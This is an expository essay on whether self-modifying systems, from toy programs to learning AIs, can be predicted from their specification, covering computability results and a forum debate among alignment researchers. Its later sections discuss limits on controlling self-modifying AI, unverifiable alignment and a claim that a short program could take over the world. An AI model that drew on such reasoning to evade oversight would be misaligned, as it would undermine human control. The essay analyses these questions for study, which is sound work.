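# Predicting the long-run behaviour of self-modifying systems from their specification

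## What it means to specify a system and to predict it

Some systems, such as computer programs, follow rules that people can write down completely, and physicists treat a box of gas in much the same way. Someone who has the rules and the starting state can run or simulate such a system and still be unable to say what it will be doing much later. Logicians, evolutionary biologists and machine-learning researchers have run into this difficulty, and some of them have asked whether it gets worse when a system keeps building new structure or rewrites its own instructions.

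A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very long list of numbers, its weights, which an automatic process called training adjusts until the outputs are good. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for others to download and run, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. The company's earlier Kimi K3 had the same number, and its files, which came to 1.56 terabytes (noted by the software developer Simon Willison in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), would fit on a pocket-sized disk.

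The owner of such a disk can compute the model's exact reply to any prompt, because the numbers come with some of the company's code, which fixes how to combine them. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the owner has to fix the random numbers too. The owner can also stop the calculation at any point and read any intermediate value, which no neurologist can do with a brain.

But the owner doesn't know how the model will reply to a prompt until they try it. They don't know whether any of the astronomically many possible prompts would get a working recipe for a poison out of it. They can't tell from the weights alone which ones matter for arithmetic, or whether the model has anything like a goal. Usually they don't know much about where the weights came from either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases, and none of them included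 the recipe for the training data. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for its V4 models is typical. It describes the architecture in some detail, but gives little about the data for the main phase of training beyond sorting it into "public" and "licensed".

### Terms, and four systems to apply them to

A *specification* is a description of a system's rules and starting state complete enough to run it, given its inputs. Kimi's weights and code together specify the finished network, but not the training run that produced it. Specifying that run would require the data, the training program and the initial weights. The *gap* is the difference between having a specification and being able to answer questions about the system's behaviour. Many of those questions concern *long-run behaviour*, meaning what the system does after many steps or without a time limit. An example is what Kimi would do in a month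 of unattended work, reading its own notes every morning, as opposed to which word it would produce next.

We also distinguish a system's *base rules* from its *acquired structure*. The base rules stay fixed while everything else changes. Acquired structure is new organisation that the system built while running and that now shapes what it does. The distinction is easiest to see in four standard examples.

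A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. The table is the machine's base rules, and anything that accumulates on the tape and influences later steps is acquired structure.

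A cellular automaton is a row or grid of coloured cells that all update at once. Each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its neighbours. With two colours and one neighbour on each side, there are eight possible neighbourhoods, so the entire rule has eight entries. Lasting patterns that form and collide in the grid are acquired structure.

Evolution by mutation and selection needs things that copy themselves with occasional errors. Some errors change how many copies a variant leaves, and variants that leave more become common. The base rules are physics and chemistry, and genomes, bodies and food webs all came later.

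Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. The training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss $L$, a number that measures how bad the outputs were. For each weight $w$, it then calculates how $L$ would change if $w$ changed slightly, and moves $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers $L$: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. It repeats this with new examples, perhaps millions of times. The training program and the network's layout are base rules here, and what the weights come to encode is acquired structure.

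A language model's weights change during training but are frozen in the saved copy. For someone who only runs that copy, the weights belong to the base rules, and the growing text of a conversation is the part that changes.

### A program that edits itself

The same shift of viewpoint affects the word "self-modifying". Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, describe a very simple computer with numbered memory registers, a working register called the accumulator, and eight kinds of instruction. Each instruction takes up two registers, one for a code number (1 means load a constant, 2 add, 4 store) and one for the constant or address it applies to. Program and data share the same memory. One of their examples is a fragment of five instructions, which looks like this if one puts it at the start of memory and picks register 20 for its data:

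| Registers | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1, 0 | put 0 in the accumulator |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 20 | add the contents of register 20 |
| 4 and 5 | 4, 9 | store the accumulator in register 9 |
| 6 and 7 | 1, 0 | put 0 in the accumulator |
| 8 and 9 | 2, 0 | add the contents of register 0 |

Suppose register 20 holds 31 and register 31 holds 7. The first two instructions bring the accumulator to 31. The third writes 31 into register 9, which holds the address part of the last instruction. The fourth clears the accumulator. The last instruction now refers to register 31 instead of register 0, so the accumulator ends at 7. The machine then stops because register 10 holds 0, which is not a valid operation. A reader who assumed the last instruction stayed as shown in the table would have predicted 1, because register 0 holds 1.

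The program rewrote one of its own instructions, but the run can also be described without any self-modification. Throughout, the machine repeated the same cycle of fetching a code number and an address, performing whichever of its eight operations the code number selected, and moving on. One number in memory changed from 0 to 31. Whether the third instruction counts as self-modifying depends on what is in register 9, where it stored its result. Had it stored the result in register 25, it would have been an ordinary data write. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) makes the same distinction for real machine code, counting a write instruction as self-modifying only if its target holds executable code.

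In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that these rules stay fixed and that learning changes other rules "of a rather less pretentious kind". He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. Mathematicians who study change over time can similarly turn a rule that varies with time into a fixed rule by counting time as part of the state, as Namikawa and Hashimoto point out in *Dynamics and computation in functional shifts*. They add that self-modifying systems are hard to represent directly because the functions cannot be cleanly separated from the states they act on.

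Cook and Reckhow proved that machines with a fixed program and machines that can rewrite their program can do the same recognition tasks in time proportional to $T(n)$, for any time limit $T(n) \geq n$, where $n$ is the length of the input. Half of the proof implements the second description above as a fixed interpreter, which stores the self-modifying program in an array and carries out its instructions one at a time. Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud reached a related result from the study of malware, which often rewrites itself to avoid detection. Their paper *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* gives a method for turning any self-modifying program into one that doesn't change its own code.

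One small qualification is that the fixed machine in Cook and Reckhow's theorem has instructions for looking up an address in memory, while the self-modifying machine lacks them and makes up for this by modifying itself. Without either device, a program could reach only the registers it names. In weaker models of computation, growth can also matter. Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, studied bare flowcharts of tests and operations and found that a self-modifying flowchart has a fixed equivalent, but that certain programs that grow as they run fall outside the class. For ordinary computers, which have general ways of using their memory, self-modification adds nothing to what they can compute.

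Self-modification does change where the behaviour comes from. The eight-operation cycle is the same for every program the machine can run, so knowing the cycle rules out almost nothing. This hardly matters in the five-line example, because the listing shows nearly everything and only one address is new. But if a program on the same machine spends a week writing and replacing instructions, almost everything that decides its next result will be in registers that were blank or different at the start. A *self-modifying system*, then, is one whose later behaviour is governed largely by structure it has acquired and keeps changing, and systems fit this definition to different degrees. The AI alignment researcher Kaarel Hänni argues in *general intelligence is not that definite* that the gap between specifying a system and predicting it is especially big for systems of this kind.

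### What one wants to predict

The size of the gap between having a system's specification and understanding the system depends on the question. In Hänni's extreme case, there is no gap if all one wants from understanding a system is the ability to print out its specification.

*Exact prediction* means predicting the precise path. For the five-line program, this requires knowing the contents of register 20 and of the register it points to. *Property prediction* means predicting whether one stated property will hold. This is easier for the five-line program, because the listing alone shows that it changes only register 9 and stops after at most five instructions, whatever the data. *Statistical prediction* means predicting averages and frequencies. If registers 30 to 39 hold the results of fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and register 20 points to one of them, then over many runs with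 fresh flips about half will end with a 1.

Turing's paper gives an example of a machine whose output can be predicted statistically but not exactly. A differential analyser was a calculating machine with continuously moving parts, and a digital computer could not predict exactly what one would type out when asked for π. But the computer could answer 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

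It is tempting to rank these, with exact prediction as the hardest. That's wrong in general. The owner of Kimi's weights gets an exact prediction for one prompt just by running the model, and a decent estimate of how often it answers exam questions correctly by trying a few thousand of them. Whether *any* prompt would produce the poison recipe is a yes-or-no question, and it is much the hardest of the lot, because it covers every case at once. Questions containing the word "ever" have the same trouble with time. Running a program for a thousand steps shows exactly what it does in a thousand steps, and may reveal nothing about whether it will eventually stop. (Some classes of such questions are undecidable: no single algorithm answers all of them correctly.)

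### What gets in the way

Predictions fail for different reasons, and more of one resource does not always make up for the lack of another.

Sometimes the predictor doesn't know the current state, the noise, or the inputs still to come. Turing's example is an electron displaced by a billionth of a centimetre, which might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He thought digital machines largely avoid this problem, because they move between clearly separate states and small physical errors do not build up. This is true of small voltage errors, but a wrong digit can still change the result, as happens when register 20 is changed from 31 to 32. Future inputs also remain unknown. Even the owner of the disk, who has every weight, doesn't know what users will type next year.

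Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from these replies how it would answer a new number. Someone who has the program can make the same prediction by running it for two seconds.

In other cases the predictor has all the necessary information but has not done the computation. Turing wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had not calculated enough, or had calculated carelessly. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to the false assumption that a mind which learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. The structure a system acquires is often hard to predict for this reason. If the system is deterministic and has no outside inputs, everything it will ever build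 follows from its specification, but the predictor still has to work it out. Tabulating every case is impractical, because even the Manchester machine of 1950 had about $10^{50,000}$ possible states by Turing's count.

The last obstacle, which is easier to overlook, is that one can have the information and the computing power and still lack the concepts needed to state the answer. Hänni gives the example of a cube. The coordinates of its eight corners specify it completely, and calculations about it are easy, but it is not obvious that its rotations match the ways of rearranging four objects. This becomes obvious once one thinks of the cube's four long diagonals, which are not in the list of corners. Each of the 24 rotations shuffles the diagonals in a different way, and four objects have exactly 24 orderings. Likewise, somebody who asks whether Kimi is honest has to decide what honesty would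 mean in a network before computing on its 2.8 trillion numbers can provide an answer.

Good concepts can also substitute for the other two resources. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Similarly, a schoolteacher who knows that a pupil has learned long division can predict the pupil's answers without knowing anything about neurons.

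Evolution presents all of these difficulties together. Hänni imagines knowing the positions and momenta of all the atoms when evolution began, setting quantum mechanics aside, and asks how far that is from knowing what evolution will be doing billions of years later. Even a computer big enough to simulate the atoms would only produce another list of positions and momenta, and someone would still have to work out which atoms made up animals.

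## The argument that understanding falls behind as a system grows

Hänni's thought experiment about the atoms is part of a longer argument in *An Advent of Thought* (2025), his series of eight notes on thinking and on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people want them to. He claims that understanding a thing is generally much harder than specifying it, especially when the thing grows and reworks itself indefinitely.

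His examples don't all support both claims. The cube never changes, so the difficulty of finding its four diagonals shows only that a gap can exist without growth. A trained network did grow, but anyone who downloads it gets a copy that no longer changes. Only the atoms at the start of evolution illustrate the claim about growth. In that example the observer knows the entire starting state, so the difficulty can't come from missing information about it.

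Hänni counts humanity as another case. People think in languages that people made one word at a time, and mathematicians add concepts and tricks that later mathematicians think with. He grants that humanity as it is now probably has a finite specification, though a big one. He is also "pretty sure" that some 1,000-line Python program, started on a 2024 laptop with internet access, would set off a process that fairly quickly took over the world. He gives no argument for this, but if he is right, a person could read the whole specification in an afternoon and miss nearly everything of interest, because the process would build it later.

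Growth can also make a system easier to predict. A child who learns long division becomes more predictable, because the observer already understands long division. Hänni's claim is more plausible for systems that go on to acquire structure for which the observer has no concept yet.

### A dilemma about mathematics

Hänni works out his argument most fully for mathematics. Suppose someone wants an AI that does impressive mathematics and that people understand, because its structure is fixed and it only fills in "content". He sketches two candidates. One has a formal language, some axioms and a simple procedure for marking further sentences as true by deduction. The other has a ready-made apparatus for modelling the world, which it fills with entities, perhaps using probability theory. In *general intelligence is not that definite* he argues that such systems face a dilemma, which one can set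 out like this:

1. A system is either confined to the ways of thinking it starts with, or able to build new ones.
2. A confined system will prove no interesting open problem and almost no textbook theorem, unless it gets more computation than would fit in our galaxy or somebody more or less hands it the proof.
3. So a system that gets far with feasible computation does it by building new ways of thinking, and comes to consist largely of what it has built.
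4. Knowing the base rules does not bring anyone close to understanding what the system has built.
5. So nobody understands a mathematically impressive system just by understanding its base rules.

Premise 1 depends on a distinction between ways of thinking and the things one thinks about, though it sounds like a tautology. Hänni considers the objection that a system might invent radically new mathematical objects forever and always think about them in the same way. He replies that good mathematicians think *in terms of* their objects. Students new to linear algebra translate each problem into something more basic, but later they think directly in vectors and linear maps. That seems right about people. But by this standard, a program that stores a useful lemma and reuses it has started to build new ways of thinking, so confinement to a fixed structure comes in degrees. "Fixed structure" also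 can't just mean fixed base rules, since Cook and Reckhow's interpreter shows that even a self-rewriting program can run on rules that never change.

The reason for premise 2 is that brute-force search takes too much computation. A program could eventually prove every provable theorem by going through all strings of symbols in order and checking whether each one is a valid proof. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about $10^{170}$ strings of length 100, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Good ideas reduce the computation a problem takes. Someone who adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one by one needs 999,999 additions, while someone who notices that they pair up into sums of 1,000,001 needs a single multiplication, $500{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}001$. Hänni suggests thinking of such ideas as "compute multipliers", and argues that anything that makes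 a lot of progress has to find many of them for itself.

However, premise 2 covers every confined system, and blind search is an easy one to dismiss. In the 1970s the mathematician Wu Wen-tsun devised a method that turns statements of elementary geometry into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. Programs that use it have proved hundreds of geometry theorems, and people understand exactly how the method works. Hänni could answer that Wu supplied the decisive idea and that the method works only within geometry. Both points are fair, but if designers' ideas always count as handing over the proof, no counterexample is possible. It seems more defensible to us to claim only that no small, fixed set of ideas goes far across mathematics as a whole.

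Hänni is unsure how strong a claim to make. He asks whether his arguments rule out any "crisp" system that proves Fermat's Last Theorem with a galaxy's worth of computation, and answers "Idk, maybe". He finds such sweeping statements scary to assert because they are unlikely to be true, but he is willing to say that building a system like this would be very difficult.

Premise 3 mostly follows from the first two. Hänni adds that a system can rework itself thoroughly without being able to change everything. For example, people can't yet alter many properties of their brain's reward system, but they can change what it rewards by enrolling at a school. An observer may be able to base predictions on the parts that stay the same, and proofs about self-rewriting agents depend on finding such parts.

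Most of the disagreement is over premise 4, which Hänni supports mainly with analogies. Someone can know the laws and initial state of a universe without understanding the life that arises in it, and can know the code of an AI-making program without understanding the AI. These cases show that someone can know a system's base rules and still not understand what they produce, but not how often this happens or how large the gap in understanding is. An observer can predict almost nothing about what a program will do from the instruction cycle of a general computer, but nearly everything about what a sorting program will do from its code. People can also study the acquired structure directly, as researchers do when they take trained networks apart. To rule out understanding gained this way, Hänni would need a further premise, for instance that the system builds new structure faster than people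 can make sense of it.

In this argument, limited computation constrains the machine as well as the observer. The machine has too little computation for blind search, so it has to invent shortcuts. The observer then lacks the concepts to describe those shortcuts, even if they can inspect every step.

Hänni typically gives the individual claims in the notes a probability of at least 0.85, but he expects a number of them to eventually turn out not to make sense. Four independent claims, each with a probability of 0.85, would have about a 52% chance of all being true. He says that the claims are, to a significant extent, true or false together, which would raise that figure but would also mean that one mistake could make several of them false. He also posted the notes on the discussion forum LessWrong, as Kaarel's *An Advent of Thought* (2025). In the comments there, he gave a probability of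 0.93 to his general picture of thinking as something that keeps developing and is never finished. He would count the picture as right if it held for the next trillion years of thinking at the 2024 rate. He called it "less clear" whether somebody could nevertheless make an understandable AI that proves impressive theorems, and said that one might first have to decide what "understandable" should mean.

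### Byrnes's reply: one algorithm finds the rest

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in the same comments. He agrees that there is no end of mathematical concepts to learn, or of useful thinking strategies, including strategies for choosing strategies. But he thinks a finite learning algorithm that people can read and understand can find all of them. He says that human genes already set up such an algorithm in the brain, and that it appears to work. He doubts that any mathematics is forever beyond humans, except for dull reasons such as having too few neurons to hold it all at once.

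Byrnes expected Hänni to object that no single learning algorithm is the best one. He agrees but thinks it hardly matters. A learner that has seen A, then B, then C ten times in a row will start to expect C after A and B. Should it expect this after only two times? What if it has seen the pattern 72 times, but then sees A and B without C twice? The right answer depends on how regular the surroundings are and how much harm mistakes would do. Many algorithms could use the same principles and differ only in such settings, and a wide range of settings will work.

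Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. Nobody found its best possible settings, but Byrnes says that if those settings had let it reach the same level in 20 million games instead of 40 million, they would have saved only about 12 hours of training. He concedes that no simple theory will predict exactly how fast a superintelligent learner figures out a given thing, but he thinks there can still be a readable explanation of why it figures things out at all.

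Byrnes explained why he expected the learning algorithm to be simple in an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, written when GPT-3 was new. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability.) He prefers to compare the genome to the code for training and running an agent that plays Pac-Man, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained agent. Engineers take the place of evolution, since they write the code. Many people instead compare evolution to the training of a network and the human brain to the trained result.

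Byrnes argues that automated search is the best way to produce programs that need little compute to run and are extremely complicated. A program that labels photographs is one example, because it has to contain a lot of detail about things like the shape and colour of trucks. Learning algorithms need a lot of compute to run and rest on a few general principles, such as that things are often made of other things. That makes them well suited to human designers, and he points out that people invented all the well-known ones. He returned to the subject in February 2026 in a post titled *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*.

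The track record is good evidence that people can understand a learning algorithm. It is much weaker evidence that they will understand what the algorithm learns, and Byrnes doesn't claim that they will. In the same essay, he expects very difficult alignment problems even with a learning algorithm that people designed. He also expects an AGI to edit its knowledge while it works on a question, so what it learns in the first five seconds is crucial to what it does in the next five. Such a machine would be a self-modifying system in the sense used here, with base rules that people can read.

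A commenter called TAG questioned Byrnes's assumption that the brain's algorithm is readable, saying that they had never seen anyone write it down. TAG also objected to Byrnes's comparison with Bayesian reasoning, in which a learner's initial probabilities matter less as evidence comes in. TAG argued that this helps only if the learner has thought of the right hypothesis, since a chimpanzee could see all the evidence in the world and still not come up with general relativity.

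### Hänni's rejoinder

Hänni conceded to Byrnes that making an artificial newborn mind that runs at a hundred times human speed is almost certainly a finite problem, and that one might solve it by working out which structures a newborn has. He also agreed that one could reasonably predict some very large effects from a finite specification, such as that a certain process will end up using the entire Sun.

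Hänni disagrees about what knowing the learning algorithm would explain. He argues that the test should be how quickly a system can prove things, since even blind search can prove them eventually. Evolution more or less failed to invent even wheels, so it is unlikely to have given babies anything close to the ultimate method for doing mathematics. People also acquire much of what they use to learn, including language, which is central to human learning but which a fetus doesn't have. Hänni agrees that important parts of the brain's learning machinery stay fairly constant as a person grows up, but he doesn't see why those parts deserve the name "the learning algorithm" more than the methods a person picks up later.

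Hänni compared the genome to the laws of physics. Someone could explain the origin of all structure by saying that a universe with certain laws, started in a random state, will probably form galaxies, then life, then creatures that do mathematics. That may be true, but it teaches very little to someone who wants to know how stars form or how evolution works. Hänni guessed that knowing a newborn's learning algorithm is much more like this than Byrnes supposes, and asked for an explanation if it isn't.

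Byrnes and Hänni are partly answering different questions. Byrnes asks whether a system will become highly capable, and a readable algorithm may be enough to answer that. Hänni asks what the system will come to think with. AlphaZero supports Byrnes on his question, since nobody needs to know its opening moves to predict that it will beat human champions. It doesn't really test Hänni's claim, which is about learners that acquire new ways of learning. AlphaZero learned to judge positions better, but its search procedure and training rule stayed as its programmers had written them.

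### How much understanding does anyone need?

Hänni calls an undertaking infinite if, after any finite amount of progress, more genuine novelty remains than people have dealt with so far. He thinks mathematics and understanding how thinking works are both infinite in this sense. He acknowledges that this depends on how one measures progress; mathematics may seem finite, for example, to somebody who only wants to prove one particular theorem.

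A commenter called Ishual made this more precise with a game. Imagine an endless series of puzzles, each as novel as the one before. The first is worth half a point, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. A player who solves the first $N$ puzzles has

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\dots+\frac{1}{2^N}=1-\frac{1}{2^N}$$

points out of a possible total of 1. Ten puzzles are enough for more than 99.9% of the points, although the novelty still to come is unlimited. Getting the highest possible score is an endless task, and getting a good score is a short one. Ishual suggested that mathematics looks finite to people trying to secure the future in a conflict, and infinite to people who have secured it and want to enjoy it.

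Ishual also mentioned proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as a finite task, though probably one very different from a few months of routine work. A computer can check a proof step by step if it is written in a suitable formal language, so mathematicians can be sure of a result even if they don't understand how an AI found the proof. The gap in understanding the system may not matter much for tasks with checkable answers.

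Hänni allows for something similar in alignment. He thinks the gap is worst for people who want to solve alignment permanently, because they have to understand how thinking develops over the long term. It is plausibly less severe for people who only want some AI help to get through the present period of danger.

### Code that depends on inputs not yet seen

In forum posts, Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates the AI Safety Camp programme, has made a separate argument about whether a learning system can predict itself. In the discussion of *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen credits its technical reasoning to the systems theorist Forrest Landry.

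Suppose an AI keeps learning new code from what it observes. If it knew its inputs in advance, it would have no need to learn from them, so its present code can't determine what its future code will be. To stay reliably safe, it would also have to foresee how its future code will respond to later inputs, what those responses will do to the world, and how the changed world will affect the next inputs. This foresight matters because control, as Ellen describes it in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, requires tracking effects inside the system in order to correct them outside.

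The obstacle here is missing information, which more computing power or better concepts would not supply. This argument against exact prediction seems correct to us, but it also applies to very simple learners. Take a program that reads numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps their running average. It can't predict exactly what its average will be tomorrow, but some property and statistical predictions still succeed. The average will stay between 0 and 1 whatever numbers arrive, and if they come independently from one fixed source, it will settle near that source's mean. To extend the argument to safety, Ellen needs to show that safety, unlike staying between 0 and 1, depends on the details of what the system learns. That is more plausible for an AI that can write arbitrary code than for a program that updates a single number.

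*Designing for perpetual control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds an argument about time. It opens with the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy's comparison between a perpetual motion machine and a guarantee that every new version of an AI will be as safe as the last. If only a tiny fraction of the ways a learning machine could change are safe, it seems likely to make an unsafe change given enough time.

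It need not. If a machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong every year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37%, and this keeps falling towards zero. But suppose the risk is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The chance of getting through the first $n-1$ years is then

$$\prod_{k=2}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right)=\frac{n+1}{2n},$$

which never drops below one half. The second machine starts out far more dangerous and still has an even chance of never failing. So the argument needs a premise about how the risk changes as the machine rewrites itself, in particular whether it gets better at checking its own changes. The post also raises the question, in a footnote, of whether keeping certain crucial code stable would be enough to keep the rest of the machine on a safe path.

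A critic of Ellen made a similar point in the discussion of the control problem, suggesting that superhuman robustness might make failures so rare that nobody would expect one even on geological timescales. The critic said Ellen's arguments show at best that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not that a solution is logically impossible. Ellen answered that unsolvability in practice would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may well be true, but the claim that the problem is unsolvable in practice would need evidence about the systems people can actually build.

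Some versions of the argument also appeal to computation. Ellen's definition of general AI includes an irreducible possibility of self-modification, and Ellen concludes from this that it is "inherently undecidable" whether the builders fully defined the system's aims. But undecidability concerns whole classes of systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that no algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a given non-trivial standard of alignment, but that people can construct AIs that provably meet it.

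*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, another forum essay, starts from the difficulty of knowing what a computation will produce without running it. One response is to give an AI good values instead of trying to predict what it will do. The essay argues that this won't help if finding out the AI's values requires predicting some of its actions.

### Where evidence has to come in

Argument alone can establish that a complete specification need not bring understanding, as the cube example proves, and that nobody can exactly predict behaviour that depends on inputs they can't foresee. Neither result implies that understanding falls further behind as a system grows, and the example of the child who learns long division shows that for some questions the gap narrows.

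Several of the remaining premises are claims about what usually happens. Hänni's second premise is that systems confined to a few understood ideas make only limited progress. We can test this one subject at a time, using examples like Wu's method, but no finite number of failures would prove it for all possible systems. To assess the time argument, we need evidence about whether self-modifying systems make more or fewer dangerous changes over time.

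The dispute over the genome is easier to test, at least for artificial networks. Researchers can train many networks with the same code and data but different random seeds, then compare their internal structures. If the structures match, the code and data determine far more than Hänni's comparison with the laws of physics suggests, although somebody still has to work out what the structure is. If the structures differ, even a person who has studied one network closely will have to start again with the next.

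## Theorems on what a complete specification does not reveal

Logicians and physicists have proved some limits on prediction that don't depend on how systems usually behave. The proofs are short, but people often draw conclusions from them that they don't support.

### Chaos

The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, repeatedly replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. A small difference between two starting numbers doubles on average at each step. Someone who knows the starting number to one part in $10^{15}$ can therefore predict the sequence for only about 50 steps, since $2^{50}$ is roughly $10^{15}$. Every three extra decimal digits of precision add only about ten steps.

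Writing $x$ as $\sin^2(\pi\varphi)$ simplifies the map. Because $4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta=\sin^2 2\theta$, each step doubles $\varphi$ and drops any whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the map only brings forward digits that were already in the starting value of $\varphi$. After 50 steps, the first digit after the point is the original 51st.

So anyone who knows $\varphi$ exactly can say a great deal about the distant future. If $\varphi$ is 1/7, its binary digits are 001001001…, and the system returns to its starting point every three steps. Any other fraction also leads into a cycle, so a finite computation can answer every question about where the system will go. Statistical prediction doesn't require knowing $\varphi$ exactly, because from nearly every starting point the system spends a third of its time below 1/4 in the long run.

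### The halting problem

A program can be hard to predict even when nothing about it is uncertain. Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and one can prove that it is undecidable as follows:

1. A program is a text, so programs can read other programs, or themselves.
2. Suppose somebody has written a program H that reads any program P and always correctly answers one question: would P eventually stop if someone ran it on its own text?
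3. Then it is easy to write a program D that reads P, asks H about it, and does the opposite. If H answers "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way.
5. So there is no such program H.

This is a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each text, D differs from every program's row in the column for that program's own text.

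The proof rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Any given program still either stops or runs forever, and the difficulty is in finding out which. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) gives the example of a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts only if it finds one. Nobody knew at the time whether it would halt, but Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, published in 1995, shows that it won't.

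Particular programs can still be out of reach of a given proof system. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that for every formal system that proves only true statements, there is a machine that never halts although the system can't prove this. Otherwise one could run any program while searching through all possible proofs that it runs forever. Either the program would stop or a proof would turn up, so this procedure would always determine whether a program halts, which H can't do. A stronger set of axioms may settle a given case, but it will leave others open. The Busy Beaver machines in the next section include some very small cases.

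A time limit makes the question decidable, because anyone can run a program for a million steps and see whether it has stopped. But any predictor that is always right will need, for some programs, about as long as the programs themselves take. Suppose H could determine within 900,000 steps whether any program would stop within a million. D could then run H on D's own code and still have enough steps left to do the opposite of what H predicted, so H would be wrong about D.

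### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. Whenever some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose somebody had a checker that could tell whether any given program would ever print a certain poison recipe. To find out whether some program Q halts, they could write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe if and only if Q halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore can't exist.

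Rice's theorem doesn't apply to every property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that one can decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states by counting them. Some facts about behaviour are also decidable, such as whether a program stops within 1,000 steps when started without input.

### A particle that computes

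Moore showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can simulate a Turing machine, so questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable even if we know exactly where it starts.

Moore's "generalized shift" acts on a sequence of 0s and 1s that is infinite in both directions, with a point marking the current position. A chaotic system like the logistic map shifts its digits one place at every step. The generalized shift first overwrites a few cells near the point, and then shifts the sequence left or right. A fixed table determines both actions from the original contents of those cells.

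In his example, the system reads one cell to the left of the point and two to the right. Suppose the sequence is …0010.1010…, with 0s everywhere else. The system reads 0.10, and the table's instruction is to replace this with 1.11 and shift left. The replacement gives …0011.1110…, and the shift turns this into …0111.1100…. If we continue by hand, the sequence returns to its original form after seven steps:

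| Step | Sequence (0s elsewhere) | Cells read | Replacement | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.101 | 0.10 | 1.11 | left |
| 2 | 111.11 | 1.11 | 0.01 | right |
| 3 | 11.001 | 1.00 | 0.01 | left |
| 4 | 100.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 | right |
| 5 | 10.0 | 0.00 | 0.11 | right |
| 6 | 1.011 | 1.01 | 0.10 | right |
| 7 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 1.01 | left |

The table has one more entry, which replaces 1.10 with 0.11 and shifts left. It leaves the sequence …0001.1000… exactly as it was.

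Moore imitates a Turing machine by writing the machine's internal state into the sequence, next to the symbol under the head. A suitable table updates both, and the shift moves the tape. To get from sequences to physics, he treats the two halves of the sequence as the coordinates of a point in a square. A shift stretches the square in one direction and squeezes it in the other, and curved mirrors can do the same to the paths of particles. A particle passes upward through the square, bounces off the mirrors, and returns from below for the next step. A finite number of mirrors is enough, and a smooth force field can replace them.

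A halting state of the machine corresponds to a region of the square, so asking whether the particle will ever enter that region amounts to asking whether the machine halts. No algorithm can answer this for every starting point, even when the coordinates are exact fractions. In the logistic map, by contrast, such questions are easy when $\varphi$ is an exact fraction. It is also undecidable whether the particle's path ever repeats and whether its motion is chaotic. Even long-run averages, the usual fallback in chaotic systems, are uncomputable in general. Yet small errors typically grow more slowly in systems like this one than in chaotic ones, because shifts to the left and right partly cancel.

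Moore concedes that his systems are "somewhat contrived", though he finds it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity are similarly complex. We think noise would disrupt a real particle's computation long before undecidability mattered. A computation that uses 1,000 cells on one side of the point depends on the 1,000th binary digit of a coordinate, or about one part in $10^{301}$, and the slightest vibration would change that digit.

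Digital computers handle noise much better, but their memory is finite. A computer with finite memory and no outside input must either stop or eventually repeat an earlier state, after which it will cycle through the same states forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable in principle, but this often doesn't help in practice, since even the Manchester computer of 1950 had far too many states to go through.

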